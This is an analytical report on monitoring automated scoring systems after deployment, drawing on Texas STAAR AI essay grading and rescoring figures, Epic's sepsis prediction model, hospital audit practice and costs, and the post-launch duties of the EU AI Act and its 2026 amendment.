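Planting errors is also a way to measure how well review works. Suppose a university adds 100 invented essays with deliberately wrong marks to its reviewers' pile, and the reviewers correct 60 of them, a detection rate of about 60%. If they also corrected 30 real marks, there were probably about 30 / 0.6 = 50 wrong marks among the real essays, and they missed 20. This assumes that the real errors are as easy to see as the planted ones. If the planted marks are off by 20 points and the real ones by 2, the estimate of 20 missed errors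 will be far too low.

Neither paper shows that review becomes reliable once an organisation meets all the paper's conditions. Gaube and colleagues tested whether people could fill in the template and whether it exposed gaps, but did not count the errors reviewers caught. The EDPS says that oversight cannot repair a fundamentally flawed system, and it supports public evaluation before launch. It disagrees with Green mainly about how much improving review can achieve. Measuring the share of errors reviewers catch could settle that question for a particular system, and Green's proposal would require an agency to have such evidence in advance.

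### What 64,489 requests in Texas show

Schools in Texas now request so many reviews of individual exam scores that these appeals look like evidence about the whole scoring system. Since December 2023, the Texas Education Agency has used an automated scoring engine to grade written answers on the state's standardised exams, called STAAR, with people reviewing about a quarter of the exam scores. Menchaca (2026) reported on the requests for The Texas Tribune in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*. According to the version published by the San Antonio broadcaster KSAT, schools asked for new scores on 2,758 reading exams in spring 2024, 21,620 in spring 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026. People did all the rescoring.

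Rachel White, a professor of education policy, thought requests had increased because teachers who read their pupils' essays disagree with the scores more often. Allison Matney, who directs a Texas centre for school accountability, thought more districts had learned they could request rescoring. The results fit Matney's explanation somewhat better. Requests tripled in the last year, but the number of raised scores only doubled, to just over 13,300, so the share of successful requests fell from roughly 31% to 21%. If the engine had become stricter and schools had chosen tests as before, that share should have risen. But the comparison is rough, because the state had also begun to automatically rescore some of the tests most likely to gain from it.

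Computers had first graded 58% of the tests whose scores rose, and people had first graded 42%. *Texas used AI to grade its statewide test*, an opinion piece in The Blaze (2026), presented these as the shares of errors made by machines and by people, and suggested that removing the AI might reduce the errors. But the figures do not show which grader was wrong more often. That requires a separate rate for each:

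share raised = scores raised for this kind of grader / requests for this kind of grader

The published figures give the numerator but not the denominator, so the table below shows what the two rates would be under three assumptions about the requests.

| Share of requested tests first graded by computer | Computer-graded tests raised | Human-graded tests raised |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 14% |
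| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 75% | 16% | 35% |

All three rows fit 13,300 raised scores and a split of 58% to 42%. If schools had requested reviews of computer-graded and human-graded tests in the same proportions as the state graded them, the last row would be about right, and scores given by people would have changed more than twice as often as scores given by the computer.

Even the true rates would not be a fair comparison, because people and computers grade different answers. ESC Region 13, a regional service centre for Texas schools, explains in *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* that the engine sends people the answers that differ from the ones used to program it or that look off-topic. Two readers are probably more likely to disagree about an odd essay than about an ordinary one.

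Schools also choose their requests selectively. A district pays 50 dollars for each test whose score does not rise, so it picks tests that are likely to rise and would matter if they did. District replies in KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) show how much the results vary. In the Schertz-Cibolo district, 133 of 452 reading tests from grades 3 to 8 changed (29%), but only 11 of 145 high school English tests did (8%). Somerset submitted four tests, of which three rose. North East ISD looked at its scores, expected no benefit and submitted none. At 50 dollars each, the unsuccessful requests of 2026 would have cost districts about 2.6 million dollars, and a district that cannot afford the risk does not appear in the data.

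### Scores that can only rise

ESC Region 13 told schools that a rescore in Texas will not lower a student's score, and The Blaze reported that no scores went down in 2026. The protection is sensible, since families and schools might otherwise be afraid to ask for a rescore. But it makes the results almost useless for measuring whether the engine is too strict.

Even if the first scores are right on average, a second reader might give a higher score to 20% of the essays, a lower score to 20%, and the same score to the rest. If the state ignores the lower scores, 20% of the scores rise and none fall, which is about what happened in Texas. The Texas result therefore doesn't show whether the engine tends to mark too low. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* quotes an opinion by Texas judge Scott Brister, who wrote that rescoring shows whether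 the machine and a human grader agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right.

The Texas Education Agency defends its system mainly on cost and speed. Scoring every essay by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost another 15 to 20 million dollars a year and delay the results. Rescoring changed the scores of less than 0.5% of all written answers on the reading exams, but schools requested it for only about 2% of the more than 3.2 million students tested. The state counted most answers as unchanged without anyone looking at them again, so the 0.5% figure isn't an error rate.

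The agency makes a better argument in a statement to The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade*. It says it trains the engines on 3,000 essays scored by people and regularly compares the engines' scores with human scores during grading. If an engine does not match the human scores well enough, the agency pauses it, reprograms it and rescores every affected answer. This is system monitoring, and the comparisons would provide far better evidence about the engine than any number of appeals, provided that the human scorers don't see the engine's score.

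Since December 2025, Texas has also rescored the long written answers of students one point below the next performance level, without waiting for a request. A law requires this from the 2027–28 school year, and the agency started early, according to its notice *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. These students' chance of a rescore no longer depends on their district's budget. But the state would learn more about the engine if it also rescored students just above the cutoff, without lowering their results.

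A systematic search can find many errors. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that, in a separate annual review by the agency, experts rescored answers consisting of a number, word or phrase on more than 1.6 million exams. About 1.7% of the exams, or roughly 27,200, gained points. That is twice as many as all the requests for reading exams produced, and no school had to notice an error or risk a fee. The errors did not come from the scoring engine that schools were worried about, because it had not graded any of these answers.

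### How overrides and appeals can help monitoring

Overrides and appeals are most useful for showing where to look. An error rate can show that a hospital's score has got worse, but not why. If 25 of the month's 40 overrides carry the note "kidney value looks impossible", someone knows to check the laboratory data. This works only if reviewers record their reasons and the notes reach someone who can change the system. Gaube and colleagues include such a route from the real-time layer to the systemic one. DUO apparently had none, since its formula stayed the same after more than a thousand successful appeals.

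A deployer can also examine the overrides. Green recommends checking them for racial disparities, which could reveal a problem in the staff's decisions even when the scores are sound. Comparing overridden cases with their later outcomes shows whether the staff's changes helped. For example, staff might approve 200 loans against the model's advice. The model probably misses something the staff can see if those borrowers default no more often than the ones it accepted, but not if they default at the rate it predicted.

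But neither appeals nor overrides can give the system's error rate. People rarely appeal scores that are too generous or that they never heard about. Overrides may be few because the system makes few mistakes or because reviewers trust it too much. To find out how common a suspected fault is, the deployer still needs people to score randomly drawn cases without seeing the system's scores. It can promise not to lower anyone's result and still record the lower scores. Texas cannot use the 64,489 requests to estimate what share of computer-graded answers a second reader would mark higher, or what share they would mark lower. With 1,000 randomly chosen answers, it could estimate each share to within about 3 percentage points.

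## Who must understand and watch the system, and what does it cost?

Someone has to draw a random sample of scores, compare them with the outcomes, and decide whether the result is bad enough to act on. That person needs to know what the system is supposed to achieve and needs paid time to check whether it does.

### What someone has to know

The person who looks after a scoring system needs to know its purpose, its inputs, the outcome its developers chose, the threshold, its known limits, and who can stop it. This fits on one page, and the table gives an example for the second version of Epic's sepsis alarm. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the performance figures, which are for MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland. The list of inputs comes from *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across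 Different Sepsis Definitions*. The first and last entries are invented.

| What to know | Entry for the sepsis alarm |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Get a nurse to check a patient before anyone suspects sepsis |
| Inputs | Age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, medication and other records; new score every 15 minutes |
| Outcome | Organ dysfunction together with a suspected infection (the Sepsis-3 definition) |
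| Threshold | 35 out of 100, which catches 60% of the cases the model can score; about one flagged patient in five has sepsis |
| Known limits | Unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, which rules out 20% of sepsis cases; probably weaker for sepsis that begins in hospital |
| Who can stop it | The head of the emergency department, or the senior doctor on call at night |

Different people need different parts of the page. A nurse should know that most alarms are false and that the absence of an alarm in the first hour means little. An analyst needs the exact definition of the outcome, because the error rate depends on it. Whoever can stop the alarm also has to know how staff would screen patients without it.

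People who know a system's inputs can foresee some of its faults. In March 2020, anyone who knew how much Pennsylvania's mortality score depended on blood tests could have guessed that the score would go wrong when patients stopped coming in for them.

### Intellectual debt

Such a page does not explain why certain combinations of inputs go with sepsis, and for a model fitted to many thousands of records, possibly nobody can. The American legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls the use of answers that nobody can explain "intellectual debt". He takes the idea from medicine, where aspirin has existed since 1897 but nobody explained how it works until 1995. Using an unexplained answer is like taking out a loan because people get the benefit at once and problems may follow later.

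People who know why a rule works can often predict where it will fail when conditions change, while people who know only that it has worked so far must wait for the errors. Zittrain also expects intellectual debts to combine as one system's output becomes another's input, and as people build models into larger products and forget about them.

Unexplained answers can still be worth using, and Zittrain does not argue that people should refuse them. It would be pedantic to turn down a life-saving drug because its mechanism is unknown, and a hospital can reasonably use a score that finds sick patients for reasons nobody understands. But drug makers have to test such a drug on patients first, and a deployer that cannot explain its scores has to rely on measurement too. Zittrain proposes a kind of balance sheet that records where people use unexplained answers, so that they can examine the high-stakes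 uses most closely. For a hospital or a lender, this would be an inventory of its models.

### How organisations lose track

A few employees hold much of what an organisation knows about a system. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that most hospitals lack the trained staff and infrastructure to supervise AI continuously, and that staff turnover makes this worse. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* cites interviews at academic medical centres that found three styles of evaluating AI: well-defined, emerging and interpersonal. The interpersonal style presumably works only while the right people know each other. A school similarly depends on one teacher if she wrote the instructions for its essay grader and kept them in her own account.

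An organisation that buys a system may never have had its own expert on it, and may not even have a record that it uses a model. In *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (2022), Liao, Adelaine and colleagues describe how UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, oversees its models, and admit that its committee may not know about models inside larger products that the seller does not market as algorithms.

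Records of the scores can also be missing. Epic's software at Stanford calculated each patient's risk of death every day, but Lu, Sattler and colleagues could not retrieve the past scores when they audited it for *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (2022). They used the scores from a single day for each group of patients instead.

An inventory solves part of this. For each system, it should hold the one-page description, the provider, the current version, the date of the last check and the owner's name. The people who sign contracts are well placed to keep it complete, because they can ask at every purchase and renewal whether the product scores anyone. Many hospitals seem to be at an early stage of building one. In *The AI pilot era is over for health systems*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, an executive at Parkview, an American health system,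 calls 2026 "the age of inventories, libraries, and feedback mechanisms".

The owner should be one person with a deputy. In a 2024 survey, 74% of American hospitals using predictive models said that several people or bodies were accountable for evaluating them, and a quarter named four (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). The paper compares this with banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors form three lines of defence. But the three lines in a bank have different jobs. When several bodies have the same job, each may leave it to the others.

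When the owner leaves, the successor needs a handover document that covers the routine as well as the facts, including where the data come from, which cases to exclude, and what happened at the last alarm. The successor can test the document by following it, without other help, to recalculate last month's error rate. If the result differs from the old owner's, the document is missing something, which the old owner may still be around to supply.

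### The Epic sepsis model

A provider with hundreds of customers can compare versions and sites, but it does not automatically learn which patients had sepsis or when a doctor first suspected it. A hospital records this only for its own patients, so it may not know whether other hospitals have the same problem.

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. University of Michigan researchers found the model much weaker than Epic had claimed. Their 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues), examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the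 stays, or 7%.

At the threshold tested, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 hospital stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It caught the other 843, so about 12% of its alarms were right, compared with 7% if patients had been picked at random. The model also added little to what doctors already noticed, since it flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

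Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* why Epic's own AUC had been so much higher. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team left out alarms that came after a clinician had acted. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh thought that the two sides had defined sepsis differently and that Epic's analysis was not wrong.

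One definition is clearly better for patients, though, because a warning is of little use once the doctor has ordered antibiotics. Epic needed someone who knew how hospitals bill for sepsis and when an alarm is still useful. More cases would not have helped Epic, which already had about ten times as many as Michigan.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It replaced the first version's fixed weights with a large set of small decision trees, adopted the Sepsis-3 definition and let each hospital train the model on its own records. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan's.

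| | First version, Michigan, 2018–2019 | First version, four systems | Second version, four systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 7–14% | 13–26% |
| Sepsis cases caught | 33% | 60% (set by the researchers) | 60% (set by the researchers) |

The second version did better at every site on every measure, but it is harder to explain. Anyone with the list of weights could calculate the first version's score by hand. In this case, choosing a sensible outcome and training on local patients apparently mattered more than a formula people could follow. The comparison may favor the new model, because doctors were already seeing its alarms and may have ordered more tests in response, making it look more accurate, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not change. All four systems had trained the model locally, so the study cannot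 show how it performs without that step.

Even the better model needs local checks. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to set its threshold at 14 and Emory, in Atlanta, at 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss many more patients. The Michigan test also excluded 30% of sepsis cases because they began in the first hour, before a blood count was available. If the model catches 60% of the remaining 70%, it gives a usable warning in about 42% of all cases.

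A provider's fix also helps only the customers who install it. Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

The provider should therefore disclose the inputs, the definition of the outcome and every version change, and tell all its customers when one of them finds a fault. The deployer should test the system on its own people, set the threshold, and send its results back to the provider. Some of these tasks are also legal duties, but a hospital needs them done whether or not the law requires them.

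### Which hospitals check their models?

*New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) describes one of the first national analyses of how hospitals use and check predictive models, which Paige Nong and colleagues published in *Health Affairs*. They used 2023 survey responses from 2,425 American acute-care hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked their models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias.

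Hospitals were more likely to check their predictive models if they had high operating margins, built their own models or belonged to larger health systems, according to Healthcare Dive. Nong said that rural hospitals and others with few resources buy models "off the shelf", which may suit a population very different from their own patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals using models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to evaluate them than hospitals using models for billing or outpatient follow-up. The researchers suspected that hospitals wrongly think of administrative models as low-risk.

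The 2024 survey shows some improvement. Chang and colleagues found that among hospitals with predictive models in their patient record software, the share checking all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71% in a year, and the share checking for bias rose from 44% to 57%. The survey was also the first to cover monitoring after launch.

| Hospitals that check all or most of their models, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
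|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Members of a health system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent hospitals | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Customers of the largest records vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customers of other vendors | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The improvement on accuracy did not extend to independent hospitals, whose figure had been 44% the year before. But hospitals that buy models can still check them. For-profit hospitals relied mostly on outside developers other than their records vendor, and 81% monitored all or most of their models after launch.

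*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) puts the overall share of hospitals monitoring most or all of their models at 53%. It uses the same survey but also counts hospitals that run models outside the patient record. A third of the hospitals using models did none of the three checks for most of their models, and 28% of that group had already added generative AI to their patient records.

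In Chang and colleagues' analysis, about 18% of hospitals did not know whether anyone monitored their models after launch, even though the respondent was supposed to be the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT. Only about 3% reported monitoring none of them. These figures are self-reported, about half of the hospitals did not respond, and "evaluated" could mean anything from a full audit to a quick look at a chart.

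### What 115 hours bought at Stanford

Lu and colleagues recorded how much work an audit takes. They examined two models that predict death within a year, one from Epic and one built by Stanford, in primary care, cancer wards and general hospital medicine. They asked doctors whether a given patient's death within one or two years would surprise them, so that they didn't have to wait to see who died. They worked out how many answers they needed (176 in primary care), sent the questions, and offered chocolates to encourage replies. Then they matched the answers with the scores and compared results by sex, age, race and ethnicity.

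The audit took 115 hours of work, about three working weeks for one person, spread over 8 to 10 months. Much of the delay probably came from waiting for data and replies. Participating clinicians most often named poor demographic data and lack of access to data as barriers. A hospital that stored its scores and outcomes together could presumably finish much sooner.

The hours produced useful information. On the cancer wards, Stanford's model flagged 89% of the patients whose death would not have surprised their doctors, and Epic's flagged 27%. But Stanford's model flagged 75% of all patients on those wards, compared with 21% for Epic's, so the better choice depends on how many conversations the doctors have time for.

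At about 57 hours per model, a hospital with 30 models would need some 1,700 hours to audit each of them once a year, close to one full-time job. Regular monitoring would take more time. *Paying for clinical AI* recommends that health systems count validation, monitoring and oversight, as well as the vendor's bill, when they calculate what a model costs. Nigam Shah, who took part in the Stanford audit, asked KFF Health News whether AI would still be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%. The 20% was hypothetical, and Stanford's 115 hours are far too few to suggest an increase that large. The cost is a bigger obstacle for hospitals with few staff to do the work.

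An audit takes about as many hours at a hospital with 1,000 admissions a year as at one with 40,000, but the smaller hospital learns less from it. If 4% of its patients develop sepsis, it has 40 cases a year. If the alarm catches 24 of them, or 60%, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%. With MetroHealth's 1,850 cases, the range around the same 60% would be 58% to 62%.

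### Can someone else do the checking?

Small deployers could share the work. Hospitals in a health system already do this in part, which may be one reason they monitor their models more often than independent hospitals, although they also tend to have more money. Hospitals that want to stay independent could use the method from the 2026 sepsis study. Each of the four systems ran the same analysis on its own records, and the researchers combined only the results, so no patient data left any site. A regional centre could supply the software and an analyst to twenty small hospitals on the same basis. Each hospital would still need to see its own figure next to the combined one, since a good average can hide a hospital where the alarm hardly works.

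Reports from the provider would be cheaper still, because one team could serve every customer, but the provider also has a product to sell. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's models performed worse, and less consistently, in outside tests than in Epic's own. But for the second sepsis model, Epic's reported AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 agreed well with the outside results. Customers can trust that figure mainly because someone else checked it. Provider reports would be more useful to them if they defined the outcome and gave the result at every site, including the worst.

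Software can handle the repetitive part of monitoring, such as counting alarms every night and comparing the count with the usual number. Some experts suggested to KFF Health News that AI could monitor AI, with a human specialist monitoring both, but all acknowledged that this would cost more. Shah wondered how many more people it would take.

Someone must also check the monitor, which is software too and can fail without anyone noticing. If the connection to the laboratory breaks, a badly designed dashboard may go on displaying last month's error rate. A second monitor would itself need checking, so the owner can instead test the first one on a past month of data in which someone has deliberately lowered a tenth of the scores, and see whether it raises an alarm. The owner can also calculate the error rate by hand for a few dozen random cases. Both checks need a person who understands the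 calculation, but they take little of that person's time.

Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, doubted that any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. The 2026 study is good evidence that at least a few large systems can with help from university researchers, but it gives no reason to think a rural hospital could do so alone.

### Why people may prefer not to look

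Suppose an analyst discovers that a sepsis alarm missed 40 patients last year. She has to explain this to the department that chose the alarm. The hospital must decide whether to tell the patients, and their lawyers may ask for her report. Her job would have been easier if she had not looked, and the future patients who benefit will never hear about her work. NIST's report on monitoring also lists incentives as a problem, along with resources. Money for more analysts would not remove the incentive to avoid looking.

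The Michigan researchers had an incentive to look, since academics gain from publishing a striking result. Most lenders, schools and county hospitals employ nobody with that incentive, so they have to create one, or at least remove the penalty for looking. A fixed schedule helps. If the hospital decides in advance to check the alarm every quarter and writes down what result would be unacceptable, the analyst does not have to justify looking. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, finds recurring support for setting monitoring targets, review dates and accountability in advance.

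The analyst also needs some independence. In the 2024 survey, 60% of hospitals made department leaders accountable for evaluating models. A department head knows the patients and the work, but she may have argued for buying the system, in which case she would be judging her own decision. The analyst could report to someone outside the department, while a clinician inside it helps interpret the results.

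An outside auditor's independence achieves little unless someone inside the organization has the authority to change the threshold or switch off the alarm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another review, found that monitoring was easier to act on when it was connected to a procedure for correcting the system.

### The committee at UW Health

UW Health at first set up a separate working group for each model. The groups knew their own models well, but nobody had an overview. Liao and colleagues describe the structure that followed:

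1. A person who wants to introduce a model fills in the first part of an intake form.
2. A central committee considers the request. Its members cover medicine, data science, IT, hospital operations, ethics and equity, and include a law professor.
3. If the committee wants to proceed, it appoints a sub-committee for that model, which completes the form and has the model tested on UW Health's own data.
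4. After launch, the sub-committee keeps meeting on a fixed schedule. It reviews error rates, the number of alarms and patients' outcomes, and reports to the central committee.
5. The central committee reports to the clinical and informatics leadership of the university and the health system.

Models already in use went through a shorter version of the process. By August 2022 the structure had overseen ten deployments and two retirements, and had stopped one model before launch. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* adds that UW Health used dashboards, held weekly reviews and tracked how many of its software licences staff were using.

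Liao and colleagues consider the monitoring successful because it led UW Health to replace some models with better ones and retire others it no longer needed. These decisions suggest that someone was paying attention. But Liao and colleagues are describing their own institution, and they do not report how many faults the sub-committees found, how long they took, or what they missed.

The committee also leaves out models with no clear connection to care, such as one that predicts whether a patient will pay. Billing was the fastest-growing use of predictive models in the 2024 survey. Among hospitals that use such models, the share using them for billing rose from 36% to 61%, so a committee with this remit would not cover a growing number of scores. UW Health's other departments have adopted similar principles, including local testing.

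Liao and colleagues doubt that they could have justified the central committee before UW Health had several models in use. A clinic with two purchased models could hardly staff such a committee. It could still pay one person to monitor them for a few hours a month, give that person access to the outcomes and permission to switch either model off, and name a colleague who can take over.

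## What does the law require after a system is in use?

A clinic that pays someone to monitor its models for a few hours a month may already be doing more than the law requires. Laws on automated scoring mainly either require that the system be monitored or let a person with a bad result ask for a review of their case. A lender can obey the second kind of law for years without calculating an error rate.

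| Law or guidance | System monitoring | Case review | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, by provider and deployer | Yes | Main duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | Yes, for fully automated decisions | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yearly risk assessment and audit | Yes, through complaints | In force for very large platforms |
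| Colorado, 2024 act | Yearly assessment and review | Yes | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | No general duty | Yes, after an adverse outcome | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| US bank guidance, SR 26-2 | Yes | No | Guidance only |
| US federal agencies, M-25-21 | Yes | Yes | Binding on agencies |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audit | No | In force |
| British rules on medical devices | Yes, by the manufacturer | No | In force, with further guidance |

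The AI Act and Colorado's 2024 act would have required the most monitoring from private deployers, but European legislators postponed the AI Act and Colorado repealed its act.

### Four duties in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on two groups of systems, which it classes as high-risk. The first group is uses listed in an annex to the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples. The second is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. A sepsis alarm would normally be in the second group if its provider sells it as a device.

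Article 72 covers providers. Under the current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 72*, a provider must have a written monitoring plan and must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime. The aim is to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including the one on accuracy. This is system monitoring, but the Act specifies no measure, sample size or frequency. It requires only that the monitoring be proportionate to the technology and the risk.

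The provider also needs data that it may not have. Only the hospital knows which patients turned out to have sepsis, and Article 72 says that deployers "may" provide such data. Article 26 obliges the hospital, as deployer, to inform the provider "where relevant", but this falls well short of requiring a monthly table of scores and outcomes. A provider that wants such a table should require it in its contract with the hospital.

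Deployers must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The quality of their monitoring therefore depends on those instructions, unless they choose to do more. A university using an essay grader would have to double-mark 200 essays a term if the instructions required it, but if they mentioned only error messages, it could arguably comply without comparing any of the grader's marks with a teacher's.

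Under Article 26, a deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This comes close to requiring that someone have the power to stop the system.

The same article requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is long enough to investigate a complaint about an exam mark but too short to check a prediction that a student will drop out within a year, because the university could delete the record of the score before it learned the outcome. Banks keep their logs under financial services law instead, and they meet the duty to monitor by following that law's governance rules.

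The third duty, human oversight, is mostly about individual cases. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, override it and stop it. Article 14 does not require anyone to count how many errors the overseers catch, although experiments show that reviewers miss many.

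The fourth duty is to respond to serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to someone's health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives providers 15 days to report an incident, 10 if a person has died, and two if it is a widespread infringement or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and correct the fault. For medical devices, providers have to report only breaches of fundamental rights this way, because device law has its own reporting system.

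These deadlines run from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. If a sepsis alarm gradually misses more patients, they may never become aware of it, because each missed patient looks like an ordinary case of a disease that is hard to detect. The decline is visible only when someone compiles the cases. Incident reporting therefore depends on monitoring and cannot replace it.

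Some scoring systems are not subject to any of the four duties because they do not meet the Act's definition of AI. The definition requires a system to be able to infer how to produce an output, and a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) excludes systems that run on rules written solely by people. DUO's handwritten formula would probably not count as AI. A more sophisticated model doing the same job might have been covered, even if it had treated students more fairly.

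### What the 2026 amendment changed

The high-risk rules were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The postponed rules, which include Articles 14 and 26, cover how systems are classified, what requirements they must meet, and what providers and deployers must do.

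The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, so on paper they have applied since August 2026. This probably makes little difference in practice, because both articles concern high-risk systems, and neither the rules for classifying systems as high-risk nor the requirements a provider would monitor against apply yet.

The amendment also removed the original Act's requirement that the Commission adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan. The Commission now has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules start. Providers still have to write a plan, but they can choose its form. A provider that waits for the guidance before designing its plan will have little time to collect a baseline.

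Guidance on incidents is also late. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025, but the European Commission opened a consultation on a draft only that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

One part of the amendment, which already applies, makes monitoring easier. European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, so many deployers cannot compare results between ethnic groups. A new Article 4a lets both providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. They must protect the data, delete it when they have finished, and keep it from other parties. The last condition could make it difficult to give the records to an outside auditor, so a deployer without its own analyst may gain little. Article 4a also expressly creates no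 obligation for deployers to look for bias.

The amendment weakened a rule that, from February 2025, required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures that support this knowledge, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A bank could meet the new duty by offering a good course, even if the person who looks after its credit-scoring system learned little from it.

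### Systems that nobody changes

The amended Article 111(2) may matter more than the new dates. It exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market or in use when the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers "operators", which includes both providers and deployers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows that the old wording set a fixed cutoff of 2 August 2026. The cutoff now moves with the start of the high-risk rules, so the postponement extended the exemption to at least 16 more months' worth of new systems.

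The exemption applies to a system's type and model rather than to each copy. According to a recital of the amendment, once a provider has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same unchanged system without additional obligations. A lender could therefore buy its first copy of a credit-scoring system in 2032 and still be outside the AI Act because another lender bought a copy in 2027.

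| System | First sold or used | Later change to the design | When the high-risk duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private lender's credit score | 2025 | None | Not while the design stays the same |
| The same credit score | 2025 | Significant, in 2029 | With the change |
| A new credit score | January 2028 | None | At once |
| Public agency's benefits model | 2025 | None | 2 August 2030 |

The law treats public authorities more strictly, as the last row shows. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems have not changed. The stricter rule is sensible because a claimant cannot take her case to a competing benefits agency. But a person is not much better off when every private lender refuses them based on the same old score.

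The exemption in Article 111(2) applies to systems whose design has not changed, which is odd for a law on monitoring. The veterans' score and Pennsylvania's mortality score both got worse without any change to their design, so ten years without a design change is a reason to check a system.

The exemption could also discourage repairs. Suppose a lender's old model predicts 20% too many defaults, and refitting it could correct the error. If a regulator counted the refit as a significant change, the provider would have to bring the whole system into line with the Act, including the formal assessment before sale. The provider might leave the error in place instead. Providers of newer systems can describe planned changes in that assessment, but an exempt system never had one.

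Much depends on what counts as a significant change. According to a recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it is in substance the same as a "substantial modification", the Act's term for a change that the provider did not foresee in its first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The recital also mentions changes of purpose, but the article refers only to design. Another law firm, COBALT, notes that the amendment does not clarify the matter and leaves companies uncertain. A small adjustment to a threshold is probably not significant. Replacing the language model inside an essay grader probably is, because a new version can change the marks considerably, but nobody will know until an authority or a court decides a case.

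Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* reported the criticism, before the amendment passed, that every postponement lets more systems in under the old terms because the rules do not apply retroactively. There is a reasonable case for exempting old systems from new design requirements, since a provider that designed a product lawfully in 2024 could not have known the standards of 2027, and rebuilding every old system at once would be expensive. The case for exempting deployers from counting errors is much weaker, because they can do that without altering the system.

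### What already applies in Europe

The AI Act's main duties do not apply yet, but people in Europe can rely on older laws. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

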